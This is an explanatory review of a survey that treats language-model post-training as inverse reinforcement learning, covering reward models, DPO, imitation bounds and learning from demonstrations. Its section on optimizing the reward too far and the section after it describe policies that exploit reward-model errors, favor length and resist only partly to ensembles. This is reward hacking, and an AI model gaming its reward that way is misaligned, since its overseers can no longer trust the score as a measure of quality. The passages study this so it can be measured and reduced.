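# Sun and van der Schaar's survey of language-model post-training as inverse reinforcement learning

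## The survey and its starting point: text generation as a decision problem without a reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. After this stage, called pre-training, it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make it behave as they want. They may train it to imitate example answers, train it on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or reward it for correct solutions to mathematics problems. Much of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. But for most of what people ask of a chatbot, nobody can write down a formula for the reward.

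Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for decision problems that lack a reward. These methods use observed behavior to infer a reward that would explain it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) use IRL to analyze post-training as a whole. Hao Sun was then finishing a doctorate at the University of Cambridge under Mihaela van der Schaar, who holds a chair there in machine learning and medicine. They use "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably to mean optimizing a pre-trained model toward specific capabilities, so their claims do not extend to the wider sense of alignment, which concerns whether an AI system has good goals.

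The central idea dates from October 2023, when Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, from an RL researcher's perspective. The essay's first takeaway is "RLHF is Online Inverse RL with Offline Demonstration Data." In 2024 Sun and van der Schaar extended the approach to example responses in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*. Two conference tutorials followed. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2024) scheduled a half-day session for February 25, 2025 in Philadelphia, and ACL's *Tutorials* (2025) lists another for July 27 in Vienna, ten days after the date on the survey. According to the ACL description, researchers usually study prompting, fine-tuning on examples and RLHF in isolation, and the aim is to use inverse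 RL to explain all three in one framework.

The survey has four parts. The first makes the case for combining language models with RL and lists three obstacles: missing reward signals, the amount of computing required, and the lack of a single algorithm that suits every task. The second covers the foundations of RL, and the third gives the reasons for learning a reward model (a learned function that scores a response to a prompt). The fourth is a long practical part on building reward models from comparisons, mathematics problems and demonstrations, and on using them.

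The survey's abstract lists several topics that have no section in the text of July 17, 2025: datasets, benchmarks, evaluation metrics, infrastructure, and lessons from RL with sparse rewards. Sparse rewards get only a short passage on how to divide credit for a whole response among its tokens, and the text ends after a discussion of the risks of reward models, without a conclusion. The abstract is nearly word for word the one for the ACL tutorial, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Alignment* (van der Schaar and Sun, 2025). The tutorial covered more than the survey, and its website lists a fifth part on reward shaping, learning from failed attempts in hindsight, and self-play. The news list in Sun's *About Me* includes a separate paper on infrastructure from February 2025.

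### The color of the sky

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition rules that determine how an action changes the state, a reward function that scores each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. RL searches for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

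Sun and van der Schaar show how text generation fits this scheme using the prompt "The color of the sky". The starting state is the prompt's five tokens (the words or word fragments a model handles) followed by two empty slots. The language model is the policy. It selects the action "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is", with one slot left. It then selects "blue", which fills the last slot. Generation ends when the model produces a special end-of-text token, when the context window is full, or after T new tokens (here, T = 2). The transition rule attaches the chosen token to the old state. Users' prompts supply the starting distribution. The discount factor γ determines how strongly shorter answers are favored. At γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300, and at any lower value the shorter answer is worth more.

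The reward is the one part of a decision process that text generation doesn't supply. The string "The color of the sky is blue" has no score attached, unlike a won game of chess. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this is true even in mathematics, where a rule can check a final answer, because no oracle determines correctness and developers still have to construct the reward signal from data. They write a decision process without a reward as MDP\R.

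The transitions matter just as much to the argument. An engineer who trains a robot seldom knows exactly what the arm will do to the object it grips, and must either try it or build a simulator. With text the developer knows the next state exactly. So the current version of the model can write as many responses to as many prompts as the computing budget allows, and training can use those responses although no annotator is present, provided that something else scores them. A learner confined to a fixed log of past decisions can never find out what would have followed from a choice that the log does not contain. (The convenience holds for a single response. Once a user replies or a software tool returns a result, the next state includes text that the model did not write, and concatenation does not predict it.)

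### Imitation and its inverse

Without a reward, a developer can use recorded examples of good behavior instead. The designers of ALVINN, a self-driving system of the 1980s, had it imitate human drivers because "drive well" is hard to express as a score. Examples also help when success is easy to score but rare. A beginner at Go who plays at random almost never wins, so the builders of AlphaGo started from human games.

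Imitation learning aims to reproduce an expert's behavior from a record of states and the expert's actions, without seeing any reward. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, treats the record as pairs of a state s and the expert's action a, and picks the policy π that maximizes the average of log π(a | s) over those pairs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model is behavior cloning on text. The model is trained to predict the next token of an example response from the prompt and the response so far.

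IRL first infers a reward function such that a policy maximizing it would behave as the expert did, then runs ordinary RL on that reward. A cloned driver has learned which way to turn the wheel in each recorded scene, while a driver trained by IRL has a score for driving that it can apply to maneuvers not in the record. The inferred reward is ambiguous, however, because different assumptions lead to different rewards from the same behavior.

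The two works use "imitation learning" slightly differently. Sun's 2023 essay treats IRL as one of several ways to do imitation learning, while the survey treats IRL and imitation learning as two separate ways of matching the learner's behavior to the expert's. Both works list behavior cloning as a method of imitation learning, but the essay's main argument contrasts the two, using "imitation learning" to mean imitation by a learner that can also act in its environment during training.

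In the usual RLHF pipeline, developers begin with SFT on example responses. They then sample several responses to each prompt, ask people to rank them, and fit a reward model to the rankings, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which converts comparisons into scores. Finally, an RL algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

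### Compounding errors

Sun argued in 2023 that the longer route should beat SFT because of a known weakness of behavior cloning. A cloned policy trains on states that the expert reached, but in use it faces the states that its own actions lead to. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never reached, where it has no training and makes another mistake.

The essay and the survey both borrow two bounds from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They bound the expected number of steps, out of T, at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's states, the expected number of mistakes when it runs on its own can be as high as T²ε. This is because the policy leaves the expert's path with probability at most Tε, and once off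 the path it may get every remaining step wrong, which is at most T steps. For a response of 100 tokens and an error rate of 0.001, the chance of leaving the path is at most 0.1 and doing so leads to at most 100 mistakes, so the bound is 10 mistakes.

Ten is a ceiling, and a particular problem may stay well below it. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner trains to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, and at test time has to work from its own output. A language model after SFT is in much the same position. The expected number of mistakes in the example is

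T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which is what one gets for a sequence of two symbols where a slip inverts everything after it until another slip turns it back. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001 it comes to about 4.7. That is under half the ceiling, but still some 47 times what the error rate would produce if mistakes did not spread.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains by cloning. It then acts, and the expert records the right action for each state the learner reached. The learner retrains on these pairs together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the training data gradually come to resemble the situations the learner gets into. In one of the original experiments, on the game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal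 planning program that could supply an action for any position the learner reached.

If the learner reaches error rate ε on the states it visits itself, the bound falls to Tε, which for the same numbers is 0.1 mistakes instead of 10.

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. In the cloning bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the DAgger bound it is the error rate on the learner's states, which are more varied and may be harder to get right. Using 0.001 for both ignores that difficulty. Tε also counts disagreements with the expert, whereas a developer may care about something else, such as whether the finished proof is valid. For a general cost, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This u stays small when the expert can repair a mistake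 within a few steps, but can grow in proportion to T when the mistake is irreparable. At u = 100, the bound is back at 10.

### From the bounds to RLHF

Sun reasoned that SFT is behavior cloning (BC), so its errors compound, while RLHF uses the known transitions and trains on responses the model itself has written, which makes it imitation learning (IL). Sun concluded that "as long as IL > BC, we have RLHF > SFT."

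The step fails because the linear bound requires active access to the expert on the trajectories that the learner generates, a condition stated directly under the bound in both the essay and the survey. RLHF as usually practiced has no such access, since annotators compare finished responses before the RL stage begins. When the model under training writes a strange fifteenth token, nobody tells it what a good writer would put sixteenth. It gets a single number from the reward model once the response is complete. The theorem assumes a low error rate, against expert labels, on the learner's own states, and no stage of the pipeline measures or guarantees that rate. Sun concluded from the two bounds that access to the dynamics is "essential in controlling the error bound." That may be true, but DAgger also needs the expert, and knowing the transitions does not provide one.

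The reward model grades whole responses rather than correcting single actions as the expert does, so it is not an equivalent substitute, though a defender could point out that Sun calls it a proxy for expensive human feedback. Its value depends on how well it grades responses unlike the ones annotators saw, and the bound has no term for how well it does this.

The premise about cloning has weakened too. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accept the T²ε inequality but ask the more practical question of how far a cloned policy falls short of the expert after n demonstrations. The older analysis gives a shortfall proportional to RT/n, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is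 also the loss in SFT. They prove a shortfall proportional to R/n for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state and a learner that shares its parameters across all steps. The shortfall then grows linearly with length if there are rewards at every step, which is as good as DAgger, and does not depend on length if the whole response gets one bounded reward, as is typical in RLHF.

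The difference comes from the choice of loss. The logarithmic loss, summed over a response, measures how well the learner predicts the whole response. A good fit therefore keeps the learner's distribution over complete responses close to the expert's, with no separate per-step error to multiply by T. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, interactive access to the expert cannot improve on this. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they trained an expert by RL and cloned it over runs of different lengths. The clone's shortfall, adjusted for length, stayed flat or shrank slightly as runs got longer. Small tests on text generation gave similar but less clear results.

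Foster and colleagues' result has conditions that real SFT may not meet. The learner's set of possible policies must contain the expert's, and the expert must always produce the same token after the same text, which human writers do not. For experts who vary, the quadratic growth can return when every step carries a reward, unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues think that cloning is probably unstable in practice and that interaction probably helps, but that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

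So if RLHF does better than SFT, the two bounds don't explain why. By 2025 Sun and van der Schaar were in effect looking for other explanations. Their survey keeps both theorems, but its explicit case for reward models is first that people who would struggle to write an ideal answer can often tell which of two is better. It adds that reward models let RL find lines of reasoning that no demonstration contains, and that they can sort good answers from bad while a model is in use.

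## Learning a reward from comparisons

An annotator who picks the better of two answers supplies one bit of information, while RL needs a number for every answer the language model might write. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

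P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust r until the choices annotators made are as probable as possible. They maximize the sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

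The formula follows from an assumption about human inconsistency. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, suppose that a person perceives each response's score plus a random error, and that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. Normally distributed errors give a very similar curve.

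Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no meaning on its own. We can use the scores to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, but not to tell whether that response is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable response.

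### Scoring text that nobody has compared

The 1952 method estimates a separate score for each competitor, which works when every competitor plays many matches. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous pairs of chatbots. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 matches per model. In a typical RLHF dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Separate scores would also be useless for training, which needs scores for responses that the model has yet to write.

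Reward models avoid the problem by computing the score from an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. In the simplest version r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ is the embedding and w is a list of weights, and fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings. Every comparison then helps to score every other text. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way recovers the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and few pairs are extremely lopsided. The first condition is strong. If the embedding doesn't encode whether a citation is real, no number of comparisons will produce a reward for real citations.

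Sun and van der Schaar adopt this distinction. They describe the older method as assuming "direct access to latent utilities," but it actually estimates the utilities from match results.

### Order consistency

A reward model may only need to rank responses correctly, without accurately predicting the probability that one is preferred to another, such as 73%. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. Sun and colleagues call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way the true reward does.

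A plain classifier can have this property too. It trains on single responses, labeled 1 if preferred and 0 if rejected, and its log-odds serve as the reward. It can misorder a pair only if it mislabels at least one of the two responses, so its error rate on pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on preferred and rejected responses. More intuitively, a better response wins more often against the same pool of rivals, so accurate estimates of each response's chance of winning put the responses in the right order.

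To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 setups with six base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without SFT) and two Anthropic datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labeled the comparisons, making random errors more often when two responses were close in quality. They trained a Bradley-Terry network, a network classifier and a decision-tree classifier on embeddings, then measured how much best-of-500 sampling with each improved the score from the labeling model. The classifiers did better overall and at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, which Sun and colleagues consider realistic for people, so the better choice depends on how noisy a given dataset is. Sun and van der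 Schaar's survey reports the classifiers' advantage under noise but not their disadvantage on clean labels.

Best-of-500 also uses only the order of the scores. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model balances reward against distance, so stretching the scores changes that balance even if their order stays the same. A classifier that wins this test might therefore do worse as a reward for PPO.

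In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt, especially when those two answers were alike. The survey doesn't discuss this result. Scores differ more across prompts, so the simulated annotator made fewer mistakes. But that annotator scores every answer on one numerical scale, which a person asked whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof may not have.

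### DPO and the missing reference policy

DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the RL stage in RLHF, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence is an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of moving away. For each prompt this expression equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), where

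π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π*. It takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible response. But solving for the reward gives

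r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* leaves the DPO loss, the average over all pairs of

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

At the start π equals π_ref, so every implied reward is zero and every predicted preference is 50%. With β = 0.1, raising a predicted preference to 73% requires a log-ratio of 10, which makes the preferred response about 22,000 times more probable relative to the other one. Over a response of 100 tokens, this amounts to raising each token's probability by about 10%.

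Sun and van der Schaar's boxed derivation wrongly omits the reference policy π_ref from both the optimal policy, which it gives as exp(βr(x, y))/Z(x), and the loss. This formula is correct only if the reference is uniform, meaning that all responses are equally probable before training. The penalty would then keep the policy close to uniform instead of close to the SFT model. The omission would also give long answers a much lower implied reward than short ones at the start of training. A 300-token answer is usually far less probable than a 30-token answer because it has more tokens, and dividing by the reference probability largely cancels that difference.

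The box also changes the meaning of β. In the policy, β multiplies the reward, so the reward difference is correctly 1/β times the difference in log-probabilities. The loss on the next line instead multiplies the log-probability difference by β. At β = 0.1, the two factors differ by a factor of 100. The survey's main text describes DPO as KL-regularized, so these look like transcription errors, but anyone who implemented the box would get a different algorithm.

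### DPO against PPO

Sun and van der Schaar conclude that DPO is more stable and needs less tuning, but that PPO with an explicit reward model can do better if carefully tuned. They say the choice should depend on the task and available computing power. The original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

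Zeng and colleagues, writing in October 2026, favor RL more strongly. They give an example with three possible responses in which RLHF and DPO have different solutions. The reference policy gives the first two responses a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the dataset contains only a preference for the first over the second. RLHF puts all the probability on the first. DPO's loss is just as low with most of the probability on the third, which is not in the dataset, as long as the second gets none. The example is extreme, since a real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but it illustrates a weakness of DPO. Its loss uses only responses in the dataset, while PPO keeps sampling and scoring new ones.

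As empirical evidence, Sun and van der Schaar cite a comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. That result comes from an earlier study that the survey had already taken into account. The theoretical point holds, but one comparison with a 12-point margin is not enough to support their conclusion that RL "is a necessary step". They also mention running DPO in rounds on fresh responses from the current model, which removes part of the difference between the two methods.

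### Which pairs to label, and whose preferences

Labels cost money, and some pairs teach a reward model more than others. For the linear model w · φ, Sun and van der Schaar recommend choosing pairs by their Fisher information, a measure of how tightly the data pin down w. With Δᵢ as the difference between the two embeddings in pair i, and pᵢ as the current estimate that the first response wins, the information is the matrix

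I = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Δᵢ Δᵢᵀ.

The inverse of I approximates the uncertainty in w, so choosing pairs that maximize the determinant of I shrinks the volume of that uncertainty. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) favors pairs whose responses are about equally likely to be preferred, since it is 0.25 when the chances are even and only about 0.05 when one response has a 95% chance. Δᵢ favors responses that differ a lot, and the determinant favors differences in directions that earlier pairs did not cover. Labeling the pairs the model is least sure about would use only pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

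All this assumes a single w, but people disagree. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three annotators rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them C, A, B; the second B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

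The survey's main proposal for such disagreement is the decomposed reward model, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2025. For each pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred response's embedding. It then subtracts the average of these differences from each one and applies principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate reward. According to Sun and van der Schaar, the first matches the majority's preference and others match recognizable attributes. Principal component analysis doesn't guarantee either result. A preference that everyone shares would show up largely in the average, which the method subtracts, and the differences may vary most along something that annotators don't care about. Someone must also decide how much weight each reward gets for a given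 user.

### Optimizing the reward too far

A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons has errors, and a policy trained to raise its score will exploit some of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, while tracking the gold score.

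The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for PPO, where a and b are constants fitted to each setup. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The team fitted this formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data delayed the fall. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings.

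Sun and van der Schaar reprint the central plot with its labels reversed. In the caption, they describe the solid lines as the score from the optimized reward model, but those lines show the gold score. A reader relying on the caption would wrongly conclude that true quality rises while the learned reward falls sharply.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Growth with M is slow because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. From a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard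 deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow with log M, since a larger K risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes labels.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy, and used a fixed model to generate the test responses. The results therefore show how well a reward model works on new prompts, but give little evidence of how well it works after the policy has changed.

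DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Sun and van der Schaar write that it tends to be more robust to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When the penalty was weak, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss, held up better than DPO.

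People tend to prefer longer answers, reward models learn this preference, and optimization exaggerates it. The survey addresses this by controlling for length in evaluation, which makes comparisons fairer but does not change the reward. Rafailov and colleagues penalized length during training and still saw overoptimization, possibly worse than before. Smaller models relied on length more than larger ones did.

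### Ensembles, written critiques and fresh labels

Sun and van der Schaar suggest training several reward models and treating their disagreement as a warning. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned from the same annotators that long answers are good, they will share that mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. In a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

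Another suggestion is the generative reward model, a language model that typically writes a critique before it gives a verdict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes results for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one generative and one Bradley-Terry. Their averages over three benchmarks are nearly equal, at 64.5 and 64.3, excluding a fourth benchmark whose questions had leaked into training data. But the generative model scores 11 points higher on one benchmark and 7 points lower on another. The paper's method predicts a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score, so it can represent divided opinion. Its 32-billion-parameter version averages 68.5.

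These benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks given pairs correctly. For the rewards implied by DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found hardly any relation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will resist overoptimization.

Sun and van der Schaar's last concern is where the compared responses come from. Public datasets mostly contain responses from older or unrelated models, so a reward model learns to distinguish between answers that the current policy would never write. DPO has the same problem because its derivation assumes that the reference policy generated the data. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Sun and van der Schaar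 regard generalization to new prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modeling. They favor small, high-quality datasets and online labeling, in which annotators compare the current model's responses. Like DAgger, online labeling collects human feedback on the learner's own outputs, but the feedback consists only of comparisons, and annotators have to be paid again each time the policy changes.

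## Learning a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration is a single example response, such as a support agent's reply to a customer or a doctor's diagnosis from a patient's record. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, call post-training on such examples alignment from demonstrations (AfD). They argue that demonstrations are less noisy than comparisons and require neither repeated annotation nor the Bradley-Terry assumption. Developers can also use private data without showing it to outside annotators. The survey repeats that paper's theory, in which a model can learn to match a demonstrator by minimizing either of two KL divergences. One leads to SFT and the other to a learned reward.

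### Two divergences

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the demonstrator gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) the probability that the model does. Because the next state in text generation is certain, π(y | x) is just the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The forward KL divergence averages over the demonstrator's responses:

KL(p ‖ π) = E_p[log p(y | x) − log π(y | x)].

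Training can't change the first term, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of log π(y | x) over the demonstrations. Since π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities, its logarithm is the sum over tokens of log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), which makes this the SFT objective.

The reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own responses:

KL(π ‖ p) = E_π[log π(y | x) − log p(y | x)].

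This requires the demonstrator's probability for text that the demonstrator may never have written, and a dataset of examples doesn't contain it. Adversarial training gets around the problem with a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration and not a sample from the model. Given equal numbers of each, D maximizes

E_p[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)].

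A single response contributes p log D + π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p/D − π/(1 − D) to zero gives D = p/(p + π), and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = log p(y | x) − log π(y | x).

The right-hand side is the quantity inside the reverse KL with its sign flipped. If we use r = log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, the model's average reward is −KL(π ‖ p), and a small RL step that raises the reward brings the model closer to the demonstrator. (The survey and the 2024 paper both print an intermediate line with the two logarithms swapped, which would push the model away from the demonstrator, but the final reward is correct.)

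Suppose the demonstrator gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, while the model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.75 for A and 0.33 for B, so the rewards are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and RL makes the model give A more often. Once the model matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both answers and both rewards are 0. If the model overshoots and gives A 90% of the time, A's reward becomes −0.41. The reward therefore measures how under-represented an answer is in the model's current output compared with the demonstrations.

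Adversarial methods keep retraining the discriminator because, if the rewards stayed fixed at 1.10 for A and −0.69 for B, the model would maximize its reward by always answering A. A KL penalty toward the original model prevents this only at the right strength. With a strength of β = 1, the formula for the best policy in RLHF gives A a probability of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and B a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which match the demonstrator's frequencies. With β = 0.1, almost all the probability goes to A.

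### GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL

Sun and van der Schaar place three older adversarial methods in the same family. Each one minimizes a divergence of the form

Σ π(y) f(p(y)/π(y)),

where f is a convex function. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses f(u) = −log u, which gives the reverse KL. FAIRL uses f(u) = u log u, which gives the forward KL. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

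These methods train the learner to visit each combination of state and action as often as the expert does. FAIRL minimizes the same kind of divergence as SFT but needs a discriminator, because we can't calculate how often a robot's policy will reach a given state. For a language model, multiplying token probabilities gives this frequency.

If the model can copy the demonstrator perfectly, minimizing any of these divergences gives the same result, but the choice matters when it can't. For example, suppose a demonstrator gives each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time, and a weak model has only two options. It can give each good answer 30% of the time and nonsense 40%, or it can give one good answer 98% of the time and the other two responses 1% each. The forward KL is 0.46 for the first option and 1.59 for the second, so SFT, which minimizes forward KL, would lead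 to the model that produces a lot of nonsense. The reverse KL is 1.18 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so minimizing it would lead to the model with one reliable answer.

The forward KL is called mass-covering because it heavily penalizes a model for missing anything the demonstrator does. The reverse KL instead penalizes responses the demonstrator would rarely give, so it is called mode-seeking, and it makes the model's output less varied.

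### Quality or authorship

The 2024 paper avoids adversarial training, which Sun and van der Schaar consider unstable and computationally demanding for language models. They train a discriminator once and use it for best-of-N sampling. Using demonstrations as positive examples and the initial model's responses as negative ones can fail because the demonstrator is usually a person or a stronger model, with its own favorite verbs and formatting. The discriminator can separate the two sets by these habits and learn almost nothing about quality. Comparing demonstrations with the SFT model's responses makes this worse, since they are closer in quality but still come from different authors.

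To address this, they use the SFT model's responses as positive examples and the initial model's as negative ones. Both sets of responses come from the same underlying model, so they differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed.

The remedy also departs from the derivation, because an ideal discriminator trained this way gives the reward log π_SFT(y | x) − log π_init(y | x), which has no term for the demonstrator. A developer could compute this reward directly from the two models, and it has the same form as DPO's implied reward. Ranking responses by it favors those that SFT made more likely, which pushes the model further in the same direction. The theory doesn't guarantee that answers will keep getting better in that direction.

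The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. GPT-4's content filter left only 25,600 demonstrations from 42,500 harmlessness prompts, while nearly all of the 43,800 helpfulness prompts received one. The experiments trained GPT-2 on harmlessness and Gemma 2B on helpfulness. SFT alone scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on harmlessness, where acceptable answers are similar, but lower on helpfulness, where they vary more.

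With GPT-4 as the judge, best-of-N using the new reward beat plain SFT in 67.7% of harmlessness comparisons and 93.2% of helpfulness comparisons. Against best-of-N using a reward trained on preferences, it won 42.2% and lost 22.7% of harmlessness comparisons, and won 31.8% and lost 38.3% of helpfulness comparisons, with the rest tied.

The 93.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the preference-trained reward beat SFT in 94.3% of helpfulness comparisons. It is more interesting that the reward learned from demonstrations roughly matched the preference-trained one. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so a reward that favored answers sounding like GPT-4 would also have done well. But separate public reward models ranked the remedy above the other two ways of choosing training data, which partly addresses this objection.

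The survey's section on demonstrations doesn't mention the authorship problem or the remedy. A reader who followed it would start by contrasting demonstrations with the initial model's responses, an approach that did worse in these experiments.

### Training the discriminator alongside the model

Researchers later returned to adversarial training. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, which uses only expert answers to teach a model to reason. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced VARL, which combines a discriminator with a verifiable reward, which is computed by checking the answer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduced PARED, whose discriminator uses only eight features of each response.

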